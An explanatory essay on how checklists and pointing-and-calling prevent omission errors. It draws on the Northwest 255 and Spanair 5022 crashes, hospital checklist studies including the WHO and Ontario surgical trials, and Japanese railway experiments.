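| After start | The last engine starts | The first officer began it without a call from the captain and did not announce its completion |
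| Taxi | None; crews can do it at any time after taxiing begins | Nobody called for it or carried it out |
| Before take-off | The aircraft reaches the runway's holding line or its turn to take off | Nobody called for it, but the first officer carried out three of its four items properly |

The crew were casual about the formal calls on every checklist. They still did most of the tasks when an event marked the start of a checklist, but they skipped the taxi checklist, which had no such event.

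The NTSB could not establish why the first officer never extended the flaps. He may have delayed on purpose, expecting the runway change to require a different setting. The investigators also suggested that habit had misled both pilots, because first officers on this type almost always extended the flaps early in the taxi, so late in the taxi both men could assume that he had done it. Like a capture error, the omission came from a routine so regular that the pilots no longer noticed whether it had happened. It was not strictly a capture error, because no familiar action replaced the intended one.

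Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the error adequately. Colleagues said the captain was competent and always used the checklist, and one called him a strict, by-the-book pilot. But the NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. It also held that the captain was responsible for setting the standard in the cockpit, and that when the first officer alone starts the checklists, the crew loses the backup of a second person who might remember them.

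#### The check that Northwest had removed

An earlier version of the procedure might have saved the flight. Until May 1985, crews of these aircraft extended the flaps to 15 degrees as they began to taxi, because the manufacturer thought this would protect the engines from debris. They set the flaps for take-off just before reaching the runway, so "flaps" was on the before take-off checklist. When the manufacturer became less worried about debris, Republic Airlines, which Northwest later bought, had crews choose the take-off setting at the start of the taxi and added "flaps" to the taxi checklist. The item was meant to be on both lists only temporarily, and in December 1986, eight months before the crash, the airline removed it from the before take-off checklist with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

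The change made sense because it cut one movement of the lever and left the crew with less to do just before take-off. But the before take-off list was the one that Flight 255's crew mostly completed. If "flaps" had still been on it, they would probably have had another chance to notice the indicator. They had time to check it, because the aircraft stood on the runway with its brakes set for nearly a minute before the take-off roll.

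The pilots then missed one more clue that they had not done the taxi checklist. At the start of the roll, they could not engage the automatic throttle because they had not selected a mode that the checklist called for. They treated this as a separate fault, solved it within about 20 seconds and continued. By then they had little time to look for a larger cause.

#### Why the take-off warning did not sound

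The last defense was a recorded voice that should have warned the crew when they advanced the throttles with the flaps and slats retracted. It had worked earlier that evening, when an off-duty first officer riding on the flight deck heard it say "flaps, flaps" after the plane landed at Saginaw. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no such warning at Detroit.

Investigators narrowed down the fault by listening to the recording of the stall alarms. The aircraft had two, with separate power supplies, and they produced an echo when both sounded together. The recording had no echo because only the first officer's alarm had sounded. The supply for the captain's alarm, which also served the take-off warning, must therefore have been dead. The unit itself showed no sign of an internal fault, so the remaining possible cause was the circuit breaker that carried power to it, labelled P-40.

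The NTSB could not determine why the breaker did not pass current. Someone may have opened it to silence a nuisance alarm, or an overload may have tripped it without the crew noticing. It may also have looked closed while dirt or tarnish kept its contacts apart. When investigators tested 19 similar breakers from Northwest's fleet, three did not conduct when closed.

The pilots had little chance of discovering the fault. The designers had intended the unit's failure light to help mechanics replace faulty units, so it did not come on when the unit lost external power. The before start checklist included the circuit breakers, which were behind the captain's seat, where the first officer could see them best. But the captain answered "checked" and the first officer went on to the next item about a second later. Even a careful inspection would have missed a breaker that looked closed or one that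 tripped during the taxi.

### What Degani and Wiener recommended

At the NTSB's hearing, a professor of management science from the University of Miami said he had found almost nothing on how to design a checklist. The human engineering handbooks contained little beyond advice to make the type visible and the list easy to handle. The NTSB's recommendations after the accident led to the NASA research, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023). In *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal version, Degani and Wiener remark that human-factors specialists had neglected checklists, although accident reports often cited misuse of them or failure to use them.

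Degani and Wiener advised designers to put checklist items in the order that pilots' eyes and hands move across the panels. The order should also fit the work of people outside the cockpit, so that pilots do not reach an item about the cabin before the cabin crew are ready. A list in this order is quicker to complete, and pilots are less likely to lose their place in it.

Their advice on critical items can conflict with this. They wanted such items as close to the start of a list as possible, so that the crew would be less likely to be interrupted before reaching them, and they thought this should normally take precedence over a convenient order. Northwest's taxi checklist already had "flaps" at the top, but this placement helps only if the crew start the checklist.

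They also recommended listing critical items that new information may change before take-off, such as flaps and trim, on both the taxi and the before take-off lists. This would in effect restore the item that Northwest had removed. The drawback is that each repeated item lengthens the list and gives pilots another setting to check that is almost always correct already.

Airlines disagreed about how long checklists should be. A long list covers more settings but takes more time, and hurried pilots may shorten it, perhaps by reading several items in one breath. A short list is more likely to get their full attention but leaves more to memory. Degani and Wiener suggested dividing long lists into smaller groups, each tied to one system or task. They also advised airlines to allow spare time around a checklist so that a crew that falls behind can catch up before the next task. Taxiing leaves little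 spare time because the pilots are also steering, talking to controllers and watching for other aircraft.

Degani and Wiener preferred that pilots reply with the actual state or value instead of a general word such as "set" or "checked". A pilot can answer "set" out of habit, because it is the right answer whether the flaps should be at 7 or 11. To answer "11", he has to know the number, and the other pilot can compare it with the indicator and the planned setting. Similarly, when the captain answered "checked" for the circuit breakers, the first officer could not tell from that word which breakers the captain had seen. Degani and Wiener also recommended touching or pointing at each control during the check, much as Japanese railway workers do.

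Finally, they wanted the last printed line of each list to be the announcement that the list is complete. Northwest already required this announcement because it lets both pilots turn to other work knowing the list is done. It could in principle also expose a list that nobody has started, but only if someone notices that the announcement is missing.

Degani and Wiener drew this advice from watching crews, talking to pilots and studying accident reports. All of it is plausible, and much of it follows from the accidents. But they did not test the rules one at a time, so their work does not show how many errors a better order or a more specific reply would prevent.

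### Spanair Flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82, the same type under a later name, crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission found that this crew had also taken off with the flaps and slats retracted, instead of setting the flaps to 11 degrees, and that the take-off warning had again failed to sound.

The crew had already taxied out once and returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics disconnected the probe's heater, and the pilots prepared for departure a second time, now running late. Spanair's after start checklist included the flaps and slats. When the pilots reached that item, the captain told the first officer to ask for permission to taxi, and they never came back to it. They had another chance to catch the omission in the final checks just before take-off, but the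 first officer recited the correct value, 11, which the instruments could not have shown.

This result complicates the advice about specific replies. When a number is nearly always the same, saying it can become as automatic as saying "set", and a pilot who expects to see 11 can say it without reading the indicator. The specific reply still gives the other pilot something to verify, but this helps only if that pilot reads the indicator.

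The warning failed for a different reason at Madrid. The investigators suspected a relay that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in it could have both heated the probe and silenced the warning, though they could not prove this. If they were right, the heated probe that made the crew return to the stand was a symptom of the same fault that later disabled the warning, their last defense.

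### Why a checklist needs its own trigger

An interruption can remove the cue that reminds a pilot to start a checklist, as well as make him lose his place in one. At Detroit, crews relied on the early minutes of taxiing to remind them of the taxi checklist. The runway change filled those minutes with other work, and by the time the pilots were free, their surroundings made it seem that the checklist was already done. Northwest's backup rule, that the first officer should prompt a captain who is late in calling for a checklist, depended on someone noticing that the call had not been made.

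A checklist therefore needs a trigger, preferably an event that the crew cannot pass without noticing. One is reaching the runway's holding line. Another is the moment before the aircraft first moves, if the airline requires the crew to finish the flap check before they ask to taxi. Spanair's after start list came at roughly this point, but the captain requested permission to taxi before the crew had completed it, so the order was only a custom that a hurried crew could break. A crew can also agree to restart a list after any interruption, so that they only have to remember that they were interrupted, not where they stopped.

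The take-off warning has the best trigger, because no crew can take off without advancing the throttles. Its weakness is that it is silent both when the aircraft is correctly configured and when the warning has no power, so pilots cannot tell the two apart. After the Detroit accident, the manufacturer changed its recommended checklist, and some airlines began to test the warning before every flight. AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents* reports that the FAA then required such a test before each take-off. Spanair's procedures in 2008 did not require one before every flight. The NTSB had noted 20 years earlier that even a test at the gate cannot reveal a failure that happens during the taxi.

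## What hospital studies show about checklists

Airliners crash too rarely for researchers to estimate from accidents how many errors checklists prevent. Infections and complications in hospitals are much more common, so since the early 2000s researchers have compared their rates before and after hospitals adopted checklists. The results conflict. Smaller studies of surgical checklists had found dramatic improvements, but the largest, which covered a whole Canadian province, found almost no change. Most of the studies measured harm to patients, which has many causes besides slips.

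### Catheter infections in Michigan

Patients in intensive care often have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart and can let bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of a program to prevent the resulting bloodstream infections in 103 intensive care units at 67 hospitals, nearly all in Michigan. The program promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site where possible, and removing catheters no longer needed. Staff used a checklist to make sure clinicians followed the infection-control steps.

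Before the program, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day). Within three months the median was zero, and it stayed there for the 18 months of the study. A median of zero means only that at least half the units had no infections in a given quarter, which is not hard for a small unit. Some infections continued, but the mean rate also fell, from 7.7 to 1.4. After adjusting for the size and type of hospital, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the final rate was 66 per cent below the starting one.

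The program combined the checklist with staff training, a cart holding all the necessary supplies, and regular reports to staff on their unit's infections. Except in emergencies, staff stopped any clinician who was not following the practices, so the checklist worked partly as an interlock enforced by a person instead of a machine. Some of the improvement may have come from better supplies. At the start, only 19 per cent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 84 per cent stocked it. A doctor who uses a different antiseptic because the hospital has no chlorhexidine has not made a slip, and a checklist would not help until the hospital bought some.

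The units also introduced a daily goals sheet, measures against pneumonia and a wider safety program during the same period. Pronovost and colleagues did not observe whether clinicians followed the five practices, and they could not tell which parts of the program mattered most. They also could not randomize, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date.

Another weakness is that 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they started the program immediately. The missing figures do not seem to explain the result, since the fall was even larger, at 85 per cent, in the 53 units with continuous data. The study is good evidence that the whole program prevented infections but weak evidence about what the checklist added.

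### Three studies of the surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, and the count of sponges and needles. Team members also introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

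*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers compared patients treated before the checklist was introduced with a second group treated afterward in the same operating rooms. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

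Within weeks of these results, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist program. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this policy as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared operations in a three-month period before the checklist was introduced with those in a three-month period afterwards, excluding the three months immediately before and after the introduction. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

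Both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the result. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomized trial from two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist at intervals of three to four weeks. During the changeover, some specialties were using it while others were not, which helps to separate its effect from that of passing time.

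| Study | Hospitals | Number before and after | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, in eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 operations | 0.71% and 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% and 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2, in Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 operations | 1.6% and 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% and 12.4% |

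The Norwegian trial's better-known result, a fall in complications to 11.5 per cent, excludes the 820 operations in which the team skipped part or all of the checklist. The table gives the rate for all operations after the checklist was introduced, which is the fairer comparison because teams may skip the checklist when a case is difficult. Calculated from these two rates, the complication rate in the 820 operations works out at about 15 per cent, still well below the 19.9 per cent before the checklist. Using part of the list may have helped these patients, but something other than the checklist may also have improved.

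The mix of operations could explain the difference in complications, because orthopedic surgery made up 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent after it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness and several other factors, and the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 2.40). But five specialties in two hospitals are very few groups to randomize, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

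The dispute continued after the trial. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) describes a later argument over whether hospitals had "checklist fatigue".

### Reported use and real use

Ontario's hospitals reported using a checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on. In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, excerpted in The Hospitalist as *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that compliance was so high. Each hospital usually had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who decided whether a team had completed the list, but a completed form does not show that anyone stopped to listen.

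Where researchers have checked, they have found much lower use. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit from a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that staff left the form blank in 38 per cent of emergency operations. They paused before the incision in 67 per cent of emergencies and marked the surgical site in 20 per cent.

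The benefit of completing the checklist is probably smaller than the Dutch figures suggest. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower when the team completed it, 16 per cent higher when the team completed part of it, and 57 per cent higher when the team did not use it. Leaving the checklist unused can hardly have made patients more likely to die than before it existed. More likely, teams skipped it for the sickest patients, for whom they had the least time. The completed cases would then have involved healthier patients on average, who were less likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues also think that this selection explains much of the pattern.

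Low actual use of the checklist could still explain the result in Ontario. Complications fell by 36 per cent in the eight WHO hospitals. If Ontario's teams had used the checklist as well as those hospitals did in 39 per cent of operations, and not at all in the rest, complications should have fallen by about 14 per cent. The confidence interval for Ontario extends only to a fall of about 10 per cent, so for low use to explain the result, teams would have to have used the checklist properly in less than roughly 28 per cent of operations. That is possible, but nobody observed enough Ontario operations to know. The eight hospitals did not use the checklist perfectly either, which makes it harder to blame the whole difference on poor use.

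### Training, trends and sample size

Another explanation is that training and teamwork, which hospitals often improved along with the checklist, produced most of the benefit. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the WHO study, the large effects came from studies that added extensive team training or used a much longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals used an educational program or some other special measure to introduce the checklist. Any difference in preparation must therefore be in how thorough it was, which the Ontario study did not measure.

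The Norwegian trial only partly supports this explanation. Haugen and colleagues expected the checklist to improve safety culture in the operating rooms, but a parallel study did not find the predicted improvement. Staff did report being better able to handle complex situations, and the researchers noticed teams pausing, introducing themselves and holding briefings. Complications could have fallen because team members talked to each other more, even though their general attitudes to safety stayed the same.

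People may also work more carefully because they know they are in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the improvement. This rules out only part of the effect, since teams without an observer still knew that their hospital was testing the checklist. The first patients in the second group also had their operations in the week the checklist arrived, when it was new to everyone. The Ontario comparison began three months after the checklist's introduction. Urbach and colleagues also tried shorter and longer intervals and got similar results, although any short-lived benefit from enthusiasm should have appeared with the shorter intervals.

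Surgery tends to become safer over time, which would have made the checklists look more effective than they were. This trend cannot explain why Ontario saw so little change, but it could have exaggerated the benefit in the other studies. The WHO study, however, lasted less than a year, which is a short time for a general trend to cut complications by a third. In Norway, complications declined during the trial, but there was no further trend once the researchers accounted for the checklist and the type of patient (odds ratio 1.01 for each step in time).

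The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect as large as that in the eight hospitals. Its confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise, which excludes anything close to a halving but leaves a smaller benefit possible. If the checklists caused the entire fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, they prevented about 60 deaths among the operations in the second period, which would be well worth the time they take.

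Small numbers are a bigger problem in the Norwegian and WHO studies. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent in the Norwegian trial, but there were too few for the fall to be convincing. The fall from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent in its smaller hospital was statistically significant but was based on only about a dozen deaths. In the WHO study, deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The WHO and Ontario studies therefore conflict less about deaths in rich countries than their headline figures suggest. They still conflict about complications, which fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent in those four WHO hospitals. Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable than following each patient and may have missed some change.

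Chance and selective publication probably account for some of the most favorable results. Among 101 Ontario hospitals, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three. At the usual statistical threshold, about five such changes would appear even if the checklist did nothing. A hospital that improved by chance would be more likely to publish its results than one that got worse.

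None of these explanations is enough on its own. The most plausible account is that the early studies involved willing hospitals with active local leaders, and that under the Ontario mandate staff often filled in the form without having the conversation it was meant to start. The true effect of checklists is probably also smaller than the WHO study found.

Recent publications have not settled the question. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* and *Transforming surgical care and safety*, both from 2025, are narrative reviews, which discuss earlier studies without combining their results into a new estimate. Urbach and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which the risk of death was 43 per cent lower with checklists and the risk of complications 37 per cent lower. It combined three before-and-after studies, so it shares the weaknesses of that design. Other recent work, such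 as *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, a 2025 study at a Croatian public hospital, tests ways to get staff to use the checklist. That study still cites the figures from the eight WHO hospitals as evidence that the checklist works.

### New practices and forgotten steps

Complication rates cannot show whether a missed step was a slip, a lapse or a deliberate choice. The main outcome in the WHO study included pneumonia, blood clots, heart attacks and infected wounds, but not operations on the wrong side of the body or sponges left inside a patient. Several checklist items most directly address those two errors. If such errors cause only a small share of all complications, a checklist could catch every one of them and hardly change the total. A checklist could also reduce complications without catching any slips, by making a hospital adopt a treatment it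 had not been giving.

Haynes and colleagues' records of six safety steps provide better evidence. The steps were an airway evaluation, use of a pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood), enough intravenous lines if staff expected heavy bleeding, timely antibiotics, spoken confirmation of the patient and site, and a sponge count. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received every step they needed rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. This average combines very different hospitals, the first four of which were in high-income countries.

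| Hospital | All six steps done, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% and 94.2% | 11.6% and 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% and 55.3% | 7.8% and 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% and 51.0% | 13.5% and 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% and 63.7% | 7.5% and 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 21.4% and 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% and 18.1% | 10.1% and 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% and 92.1% | 12.4% and 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% and 51.7% | 6.1% and 3.6% |

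Hospital 5 had by far the largest fall in complications. Its staff recorded no sponge counts before the study and completed one for 92.4 per cent of patients afterwards. Timely antibiotics rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The combined score stayed at zero because staff rarely did the airway evaluation in either period. Staff had not been forgetting to count sponges, since counting was not part of their routine. The checklist gave this hospital new practices, and its patients benefited. Across the other seven hospitals, complications fell from about 10 to 7 per cent.

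Some of the improvement also came from reorganizing how staff gave antibiotics. The program encouraged them to give the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common, and three of the eight hospitals had to change their practice to do this. Moving a task to a place where it is easier to do on time can prevent omissions even if nobody's memory improves.

Hospital 1 comes closer to a test of slips, because its staff already performed the six steps almost every time. They missed at least one step for about 6 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. On this evidence, the checklist did not reduce the omissions that remain when a step is already routine. But this is a single hospital, and staff may have skipped some of the steps deliberately or done them without recording them. Similarly, six of the hospitals already completed sponge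 counts for more than 97 per cent of patients, which left little for the checklist to improve.

Yet complications at hospital 1 fell by about two-fifths. If the checklist caused this, it must have worked through something other than the six recorded steps, such as the introductions and briefings, which Haynes and colleagues could not measure. Otherwise, a change unrelated to the checklist caused it. Either way, the drop in complications does not show that staff omitted fewer of the recorded steps.

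### Missed steps in simulated emergencies

Arriaga and colleagues (2013) measured omissions directly by having 17 operating-room teams handle a total of 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team used a set of crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest. Teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps without the checklists and 6 per cent with them. After adjusting for the hospital, the type of emergency, learning and fatigue, the researchers estimated that the risk of missing a step was 72 per cent lower with the checklists (95% confidence interval 58 to 82 per cent).

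This design avoids most of the problems in the surgical studies. The same teams worked with and without the checklists, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. Each emergency also had set steps that researchers could mark as done or missed. In one scenario, the patient had malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anesthetics. According to Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management*, teams with checklists completed all seven critical steps, which included giving the drug dantrolene, cooling the patient and turning off the anesthetic gas.

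The trial shows that a checklist can greatly reduce omissions when a team has it at hand and uses it, but not how often a team in a real emergency would remember to pick it up. 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* reports that 97 per cent of participants would want the checklist used if they were the patient, but people who approve of it may still forget it in a crisis. No real patients took part, so the trial does not show how many lives the extra steps would save.

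It also tested a different kind of checklist from the one that failed at Detroit. Hoffman explains in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that these events need a rapid, coordinated response. They are also so rare that most teams have little practice handling them, whereas capture errors come from too much practice. A crisis checklist, like a pilot's do-list for emergencies, therefore mainly supplies steps that people might not recall.

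Habit and poor recall can both lead to missed steps in the same emergency. Turning off the anesthetic gas, for example, goes against what an anesthesiologist does in the middle of almost every other operation, so either could explain why that step was missed. The trial's measure did not distinguish between the two causes.

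## Pointing and calling: the practice and its measured effect

A train driver passes too many signals to read a checklist at each one. Japanese drivers instead point at each signal and call it out. The method's reputation is based largely on one laboratory experiment in which errors fell by 84 per cent. Much less evidence comes from railways and other workplaces, and little of it concerns capture errors.

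### One cycle at a signal

Before leaving a station, a train driver using pointing and calling looks at the departure signal, the first one beyond the platform, stretches out his arm and points at it with his index finger. He says "departure, proceed", and only then moves the controls. "Departure" names the signal and "proceed" is what it shows, as Sato (2023) explains in *Research on the Prevention of Prospective Memory Errors in Train Drivers*.

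The colored lights on a Japanese signal can show five states: "proceed", three kinds of reduced speed, and "stop". In Sato's example, one yellow light limits the train to 45 km/h and two yellow lights limit it to 25. The driver therefore has to read the lights to know which word to say. Degani and Wiener wanted pilots to give this kind of specific reply instead of "set" or "checked".

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches a longer version to staff in social welfare facilities. The worker looks at the object, points at it with the right arm outstretched and says what needs checking. The worker then raises the hand to the ear and pauses to consider whether everything is in order. If it is, the worker swings the hand down towards the object and calls "yoshi" ("good"). Where staff cannot shout or make large gestures in front of residents, the ministry suggests touching the object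 silently.

The pause adds a check of whether the setting is right, which the driver's short call lacks. When the driver says "Departure, proceed", he reports what the signal shows, but an accurate report does not always expose a capture error. A pilot who has set the flaps to his usual 7 degrees when today's runway requires a different setting can still point at the indicator and correctly say "flaps, 7". He will catch the error only if he also asks whether 7 is right for that runway.

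### From the locomotive cab to the subway platform

The practice is more than a century old, but its origin is uncertain. In 2008, The Japan Times retold a story about Yasoichi Hori, who drove steam locomotives in the early 1900s and was supposedly losing his sight. Hori worried that he would miss a signal, so he called out each one to his fireman, who called back to confirm it. An observer thought this was an excellent way to reduce errors, and by 1913 a railway manual included it under the name *kanko oto*, or call and response.

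Crews began to add pointing in the late 1920s. Nishiue, a former train crew member, writes in *Pointing and Calling* that Japanese National Railways first required employees to point when they called out signals in 1970. The method had also changed by then. Hori's fireman looked at the same signal as the driver and could disagree, much like the second pilot in challenge and response. A driver alone in the cab hears only his own voice, so the modern practice is often one person's check on himself.

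Other Japanese industries adopted the method largely because the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association has taught it since the 1980s. It did not spread abroad as easily. Kazumi Tabata of the association told The Japan Times that Europe and the United States had concentrated on changing machinery and systems, while Japan had worked more on operator accuracy. He thought both were necessary. Embarrassment may also be an obstacle, since even Japanese companies have to work hard to help new employees overcome it.

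The New York subway adopted a form of pointing in 1996, after train doors opened in a tunnel several times. Before opening the doors, the conductor must point at a black-and-white striped board opposite the window. The board hangs at the middle of the platform, so a conductor who can see it knows that both ends of the train have reached the platform. The doors must stay closed if the conductor cannot see the board.

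This arrangement has an advantage over pointing at a signal. A driver can point at a red signal and say "proceed" out of habit, but a conductor whose train has stopped in the wrong place has no board to point at, which is a cue that something is wrong. The conductor can still open the doors, however, so the arrangement is not an interlock.

Toronto's subway introduced a similar rule after conductors opened doors on the wrong side of the train. Its guards point at a green triangle on the platform wall. The city's streetcar operators stop at each track switch and point at it before going on, to avoid taking the wrong route. Each switch is a literal branch point, like the Saturday driver's traffic lights. GO Transit, the region's commuter railway, adopted pointing and calling in March 2021. A crew member points towards both ends of the train and announces that the platform is clear, once before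 opening the doors and again after closing them.

### The 84 per cent figure

Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita (1965) ran the earliest known experiment on the method. According to *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, participants pointed and called, only pointed, only called, or did neither before responding to one of five visual stimuli, shown in random order. Pointing and calling significantly reduced errors. Crews had by then been pointing at signals for more than thirty years.

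The figures people usually quote come from a later experiment with the same four conditions. The ministry credits it to the Railway Technical Research Institute and dates it to 1994.

| What participants did before pressing a button | Wrong presses per 100 | Share of the errors made with no check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | 100% |
| Called only | 1.0 | 42% |
| Pointed only | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 | 16% |

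The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare tells employers in a leaflet that pointing and calling cuts mistakes to about a sixth. In absolute terms, participants made two fewer wrong presses per hundred when they pointed and called.

This is very probably the experiment published as Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Shigeru Haga, a psychologist who had worked at the state railway's research institute, summarizes it in *How can psychology contribute to safety?* (Haga, 2017). Colored circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button for each color as quickly and accurately as they could. Haga and his colleagues randomly assigned participants to the four conditions in the table. He says safety trainers still use the results, which fits the ministry's use of the figures. But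 he does not mention 1994, and the matching conditions are only weak evidence that the two experiments are the same, because the design came from Kiyomiya's experiment.

According to Haga, the drop in errors from calling alone was not statistically significant, although The Japan Times reported significant drops from both pointing alone and calling alone. People who both pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than each of the other three groups.

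In these figures, pointing and calling do not appear to strengthen each other. If they worked independently, pointing would leave 32 per cent of the errors and calling would leave 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of the original errors. The actual figure was 16 per cent, so each seems to contribute roughly what it does alone.

This calculation is uncertain because the ministry's chart omits the number of participants and the number of presses. If a group made 1,000 presses, a rate of 0.38 per cent would mean about four errors, and one careless participant could double that number. The ranking of the four conditions is therefore more reliable than the size of the reduction.

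Response times matter too, because people who take longer over a choice usually make fewer errors. If pointing and calling worked only by slowing people down, telling them to wait a second might work as well. Haga reports no significant difference in response time between the four conditions. Ten years earlier, in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007), he wrote that response times from the same study gave some support to the idea that the method prevents hasty errors. Both statements could be true if, for example, very fast responses became rarer while the average hardly changed. Haga doesn't explain in either account whether the measured time included the gesture itself.

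Outside the laboratory, pointing and calling takes time. *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* recommends it for work in which accuracy matters more than speed, and warns that it could do harm in sports, where players must act at once. This does not settle whether haste is the main explanation. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) tested five proposed functions of the method in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*.

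### When a signal prompts the wrong response

Pressing the wrong button in a hurry is a slip, but not usually a capture error. The colors came in random order, so participants had no familiar sequence to follow out of habit. Another experiment in the 1996 paper comes closer to testing capture errors. An improper visual signal prompted participants to respond wrongly, and pointing and calling significantly reduced these errors.

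Japanese railways call such errors *tsurikomare*, or "being drawn in." Sato gives the example of a driver on a stretch with a temporary limit of 35 km/h who passes a signal that would normally allow 45. The driver should ignore the signal but responds by speeding up to 45.

He also describes a collision that Japanese accident investigators reported on in 2003. A driver had stopped at a red signal. The rules of the time let him pass it after a minute, but only at 15 km/h or less and ready to stop, because another train might be in the section ahead. The driver then saw a repeater, which shows in advance what the next main signal is displaying. It showed "proceed", and he accelerated and hit a train that had stopped after striking an animal.

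The driver knew not to speed up for the repeater. But a "proceed" signal ordinarily means that he may, and he had presumably sped up in response to one many times. This is a capture error in the strict sense, triggered by a signal that was working correctly. Railways have since changed the procedure, and drivers now generally contact a controller, who confirms that the section is empty before allowing the train to move.

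Pointing and calling might not have saved him. "Repeater, proceed" would have been a correct reading, and saying it might even have encouraged him to accelerate. It would have helped only if the extra moment had reminded him of the rule. The 1996 experiment suggests that this can happen, at least in a laboratory. But as Sato points out, it does not show whether the pointing or the calling made the difference. A laboratory experiment also cannot reproduce the effect of years of practice in obeying a tempting signal.

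#### Calling out the exception instead of the signal

Sato's own experiments tested a variation in which people say what they must do differently instead of what they see. He chose it because of a pattern in speeding incidents at one Japanese railway company. Over ten years, about 70 per cent of the incidents happened on stretches with a temporary speed limit, and forgetting played a part in about 70 per cent of those, or roughly half of all the incidents. Like the Saturday driver, these train drivers had to make an exception on a route they knew by heart.

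In Sato's method, advance calling, the driver repeats the exception aloud while driving, or imagines carrying it out and describes this aloud beforehand. The driver does not have to point. Sato first tried repetition with 120 students, who pressed a button when a number appeared on a screen and pushed a joystick in the direction of any arrow that appeared. They had to ignore arrows pointing in one particular direction. When the background occasionally turned pink, they had to say, for example, "ignore up" before responding.

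Students pushed the joystick for a forbidden arrow significantly more often in the round with calls than in the round without them, and their other responses were slower. Sato's explanation is that watching for the pink background used up attention the students needed for the arrows.

He then removed the pink cue and tested 122 other students. They first practised responding to every arrow, which gave them a weak habit to overcome. One group repeated the exception whenever they liked during the task. Another said it three times beforehand and spent 30 seconds imagining themselves ignoring the arrow. Both groups made fewer errors than a group that did neither, and their other responses did not get worse.

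This is encouraging, but the overall difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.048). Sato also did not record how often the students in the first group spoke. The students who did neither had no equivalent time to rehearse the exception, so the benefit may have come from thinking about it more rather than from saying it aloud.

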